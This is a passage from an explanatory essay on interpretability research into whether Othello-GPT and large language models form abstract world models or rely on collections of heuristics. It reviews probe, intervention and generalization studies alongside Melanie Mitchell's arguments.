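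Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), a later team that included two of the students, tested whole groups of neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted each neuron with a small decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off all the neurons that matched a chosen three-square pattern. A move's probability fell by 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The paper's abstract gives a larger ratio, 5–10 to one, which depends on counting how often the probability collapsed to a small fraction of its old value and on leaving out the 12 squares around the centre. Even then, the probability fell below 1% of its old value in only 7.7%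 of cases. The neurons evidently perform some of the computation that the trees describe, but Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms.

More than half of the layer-5 neurons don't fit a compact tree. Some may follow rules that need more than four questions, and others may take part in computations spread over many neurons. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who identified global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. They say these circuits are not rule-based in their sense. If so, local rules are only part of how the network computes the board. The students had allowed for this in 2024, when they wrote that they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

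### Epicycles or an orrery

Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that if the students' conjecture is correct, Othello-GPT's representations are more like Ptolemy's epicycles than a modern orrery. They yield mostly accurate predictions, but they would be neither efficient nor abstract in her sense.

Representing the board, using it and computing it compactly are separate things. The A4 rule is part of how the network computes the board. The resulting board is easy to use, since a weighted sum can read it, a single vector can change it, and the later layers act on it. When Mitchell introduces linear probes, she says that activations they can read would make it easy to answer questions about the board, as an orrery does for the planets. By that standard the network's board is efficient, at least for questions about the current position. She could reply that a person can also use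 their model of Othello to work out what would happen if Black played here and White replied there. None of these experiments shows that the network can work through such a sequence internally.

Mitchell's comparison with Ptolemy is also more favorable to the network than she seems to intend. Ptolemy was wrong about the causes of planetary motion, but astronomers could use his system to calculate where a planet would be on a future date. His system is therefore a kind of orrery on Andreas's scale.

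Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who defend the world-model claim, accept that there are brittle heuristics, citing Nanda and colleagues and the Hazineh team rather than the students. They take an approximate fit to their definition as evidence for "a world model that only partially explains the system's behavior", so the remaining dispute is about how much the heuristics matter.

A person who follows a game from a list of moves keeps one board and updates it after each move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT can't do this. To work out what move 20 flips, it needs the board after move 19, which depends on move 18, and so on. At each layer, the computation for one move can use only what the layers below produced for earlier moves, so the chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the number of layers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, and the network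 has eight. It has to work on many moves at once from partial results, and heuristic rules that are probably right are a natural way to do that. The design ruled out the most obvious compact algorithm before training began, so its absence is weak evidence about what learning to predict sequences produces in general, though this doesn't make the rules any more abstract.

Some readers of the students' report also argued that a compact algorithm may not look compact when it runs in parallel. A fast adding circuit in a computer chip, for example, performs many small logical operations at once instead of working from right to left and carrying as it goes. Some designs compute an answer for each possible carry and then discard the wrong one. Someone who examined the parts one by one would see only local checks, some of them wrong, even though a short set of rules generates the whole circuit.

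A computation that uses many local rules may still be compact if a short recipe could generate them, such as "do this for every square in every direction". The pattern neurons look as if they might come from such a recipe, because they cover most of the lines on the board. The A4 rule is evidence against such a recipe, because it doesn't carry over to equivalent squares, but it is only one rule. Comparing the rules for equivalent squares across the whole board would be a better test, and Singh and colleagues' catalogue of neurons makes it feasible.

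## From a fixed board game to new situations and to language

A collection of local rules could predict Othello moves almost perfectly and still be useless once the game changed. Mitchell (2023) raised this worry in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, a November column for Science, more than a year before her Substack posts. She called the Othello result "a fascinating proof of principle" because it showed that training on sequences can produce a useful internal representation of a simple world. But she saw a "chasm" between that result and Ilya Sutskever's claims about ChatGPT.

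Sutskever had said in an interview that a network trained to predict the next word in many texts learns a world model that includes people's hopes, dreams and motivations. He called the result "compressed, abstract, usable". Mitchell applied this standard to Othello-GPT, asking whether it had such a model of the board, the pieces, the players and the rules. Li and colleagues had claimed only that the network represented the state of the board.

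Mitchell wrote that a humanlike model of Othello would also encode the rules, support reasoning about strategy, handle moves unlike those in training, adapt to variants of the game and help the system explain its decisions. Encoding the rules and adapting to variants are better tests of Othello-GPT than strategy and explanation, which it couldn't fairly be expected to show. Its training games consisted mostly of random moves, so predicting them didn't require strategy, and it can't explain its decisions with a vocabulary of only 60 squares.

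Mitchell later recalled in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the 2022 paper had left her unimpressed at first, but in the column she describes its probes and interventions without reservation and accepts that the network uses its board. She had probably changed her mind by then, since Nanda and colleagues had published their linear probes two months earlier, although she doesn't mention them in the column.

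Mitchell mainly disagrees with people who extrapolated further from the result than the 2022 paper did. Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World?*, called the work a "compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He thought the researchers had shown that the network discovered the rules for placing discs, but they had tested for the contents of squares. He also had "little doubt" that LLMs trained on human text build world models. His evidence was that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages, which is interesting but unrelated to Othello.

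### Changing the rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third, Iago, is ordinary Othello with the words for the squares shuffled.

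They scored each network with

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D(P\,\|\,Q)}{D(P\,\|\,U)},$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of next moves, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ is a uniform guess and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a guesser scores 0. A network trained on both Othello and NoMidFlip scored 0.991 on the first and 0.983 on the second, against 0.995 and 0.988 for networks that had learned only one game.

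The two games shared most of their board representation. The researchers could edit the board in one game with vectors from a probe fitted to the other, nearly as well as with the first game's own vectors. For Othello and Iago, the probe vectors looked unrelated until the researchers rotated one set, which raised their similarity to 0.98 (random vectors reach 0.68 after the same procedure). So the encoding of the board can be independent of the words for the squares, and largely independent of the flipping rule. This is the best evidence so far that the board representation is abstract in something like Mitchell's sense.

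Many sequences of moves are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a few components in layers 4 and 5 that determine which rules the network applies. When the moves so far were legal in both games, 48% of the probability that the network gave to next moves legal in only one game went to Othello moves. The researchers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by altering those components.

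However, each network had seen 20 million games of every variant it was tested on, so it had learned two games rather than learning one and adapting to another. The results for DelFlank suggest that the network keeps a second board only where training rewards it. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be possible Othello games at move 10. On sequences that fit both games, a probe for the Othello board was correct about 99% of the time and a probe for the DelFlank board about 67%. The network is right to treat such a sequence as Othello, because it is far more likely to come from that game, but the network doesn't look able to switch rules on request.

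Sudoku provides another case in which a representation follows the rules of a game. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on the steps of a Sudoku solver. Linear probes detected perfectly whether a digit appeared in a given row, column or box, but identified the digit in a given cell only 80% of the time. The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because each word of the input names a digit and its cell, so a linear function can get the same information by simple counting. More interestingly, the network represented individual cells less precisely than the facts that Sudoku's rules depend on, even though the cells were just as easy to read from the input.

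### New questions about the same board

A network whose knowledge is organised around the board should easily learn new tasks that depend on the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on a 12-layer transformer and four other kinds of network, all trained to predict Othello moves. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers when the boards differ.

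| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

A perfect score is 1 in both columns. Training on Othello didn't improve the first score and made the second worse. The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves, and its score on those boards fell to 0.458. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks group positions by their legal moves instead of using the full board.

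The second column is hard to interpret. All these positions come from the first ten moves, so most of their squares are the same, but because the labels are random, the correct answers for similar boards are unrelated. A network that represented every square perfectly might well give similar answers for similar boards and be penalized for it. The first column is easier to interpret, because a network that relied only on the board would score 1.

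Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to answer more natural questions, and Othello training helped a great deal. The transformer's accuracy at telling which colour had more discs was 95.6% with Othello training and 75.4% without it. Its accuracy at telling whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half was 96.5% with the training and 85.5% without it. These results are evidence that the network meets Mitchell's requirement of efficiency.

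The paper treats the two sets of results as consistent because, it says, networks that scored better on the random-label test also did better on the natural questions. But it reports the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, they are about −0.48 for the question of which colour has more discs and −0.96 for a similar question about the edge squares. Networks that scored higher on the random-label test therefore tended to do *worse* on the natural questions. One untrained network accounts for much of the −0.96, so the safest conclusion is that the random-label test doesn't predict how well a network will reuse its board.

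Their work on planetary orbits is better evidence for Mitchell's view. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples, and some of these laws left out the distance between planet and sun. On Andreas's scale, this network is an excellent orrery but not a simulator.

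### The 10×10 board

Mitchell's example of a new situation was Othello on a 10×10 board. All the Othello experiments above used an 8×8 board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also used an 8×8 board in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, where they trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

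Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence for a world model considerably stronger than the evidence in earlier work, partly because different models' activations matched closely once aligned, with similarities of 73–97% on synthetic games. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 27–38% of the time. Models that play this badly are very unlikely to share an accurate representation of the board. Their activations may match because they all store a similar record of the same moves.

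Models already trained on language often did worse than copies without that training. With 2,000 synthetic games, for instance, GPT-2's error rate was 74% with language training and 49% without it, though Mistral showed the opposite pattern. This doesn't tell us much about whether LLMs have abstract knowledge of board games, because the games were presented only as lists of squares, with little to connect them to any text about Othello in the models' earlier training.

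A literal 10×10 test would not be informative either. The larger board has 96 squares to play on, but Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 words, so it would fail regardless of its internal model because it couldn't output moves to the other squares. A fairer test would train it on a modest number of 10×10 games and check whether it learned faster than an untrained network. If it did, something it had learned about Othello would have carried over. The A4 rule from the previous section probably wouldn't help much, but the general form of a legal move might.

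### Heuristics and maps in language models

Mitchell gives one sentence of evidence that language tasks also rest on heuristics. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she notes that other researchers have found collections of heuristics that probably underlie transformers' imperfect arithmetic and route planning. For arithmetic, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who also call what they found a bag of heuristics.

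Arithmetic is in one way a better example than Othello, because there is a short method that children learn at school and that LLMs have surely read about. But an LLM that answers immediately has a limited number of layers, just as Othello-GPT does. If it writes out its steps, it can use each result in the next step and follow the school method for as long as the sum requires. It could follow the method correctly even if it used heuristics within each step.

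There is also evidence of maps in LLMs, and some of it holds up after accounting for what place names alone reveal. Garg re-examined a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2, an open LLM. The spelling of a place's name is itself a clue to its location. A predictor given only fragments of names explained 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world ($R^2 = 0.61$) and 46% for places in the United States. The probes still recovered 63–77% of the remaining variation.

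For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The probes scored 0.22 on the smaller Llama-2 model and 0.36 on the larger one, which is no clear evidence of a city map. Even the world map may depend less on the LLM than it seems. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that counts of which words appear together also contain a rough map. A floor based on spelling doesn't account for those counts.

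Garg's results for truth are more striking. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Within some sets of statements, such as comparisons of numbers, a predictor that used only the wording was right 97–99% of the time. But when Garg trained such a predictor on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. Something in the activations tracks truth, or something close to it, across very different subjects. But probes for a user's age, gender, education or social status did little better than a predictor that used only the text, which reached 92–98%.

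A fixed map of cities or facts doesn't change as the model reads. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied something closer to following an Othello game. They gave six open LLMs long strings of the letters F, Q and V, produced by simple random processes. Each process has a few hidden states. At every step it emits a letter and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the letters predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of emitting letter $x$ while moving from one state to another, the update after seeing $x$ is

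$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Linear probes recovered these probabilities with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 processes. The researchers designed 30 of the processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The encoded probabilities also affected the models' predictions, since replacing them with unrelated ones made the predictions much worse, while edits that kept them correct left the predictions about as good as before.

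The models worked out a new process from the text in front of them, a kind of adaptation that nobody has shown in Othello-GPT. But they were slow, needing 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions levelled off, and the researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well. The model they examined most closely typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters. Its activations seem to contain a better estimate than the one it uses, and how it computes that estimate is still unknown. Mitchell could fairly reply that heuristics might account for these results too.

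Tests that look only at a model's answers have had mixed results. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes tasks such as following people as they change places in a line. LLMs generally did better than a baseline that ignored the changes, but some lost track as the number of changes grew. Vafa and colleagues also gave three LLMs from 2025 the positions of a planet and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly failed to predict the remaining values.

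### Brittleness and new problems

In February 2025 Mitchell wrote that LLMs were much less brittle than older networks but still failed in new situations, possibly because they relied on much larger bags of heuristics. She guessed that people form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints.

She hasn't revised this view in any later statement discussed here. In her June 2026 Yale Review piece, *Jagged Intelligence*, she wrote that whatever world models LLMs may have "are not like ours". Her evidence was the models' uneven performance. In one example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. She also quoted Sutskever, who said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically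 worse than people". He and Mitchell now seem to agree on this weakness, though he still holds that predicting text well requires understanding the world.

The same essay acknowledges that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't simply look up the solutions. This makes it hard to argue that LLMs only retrieve stored text.

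Mitchell's hypothesis is harder to refute, because a bag of heuristics can produce new things. A model might find a proof by understanding the problem abstractly, or by trying a vast number of steps that its heuristics suggest and discarding those that fail. The proof looks the same either way, just as a legal Othello move looks the same whether or not the network represents the board. But such successes cast doubt on the link she draws between heuristics and brittleness. Either these models contain more abstract representations than she has acknowledged, or large collections of heuristics can handle more novelty than she expected.
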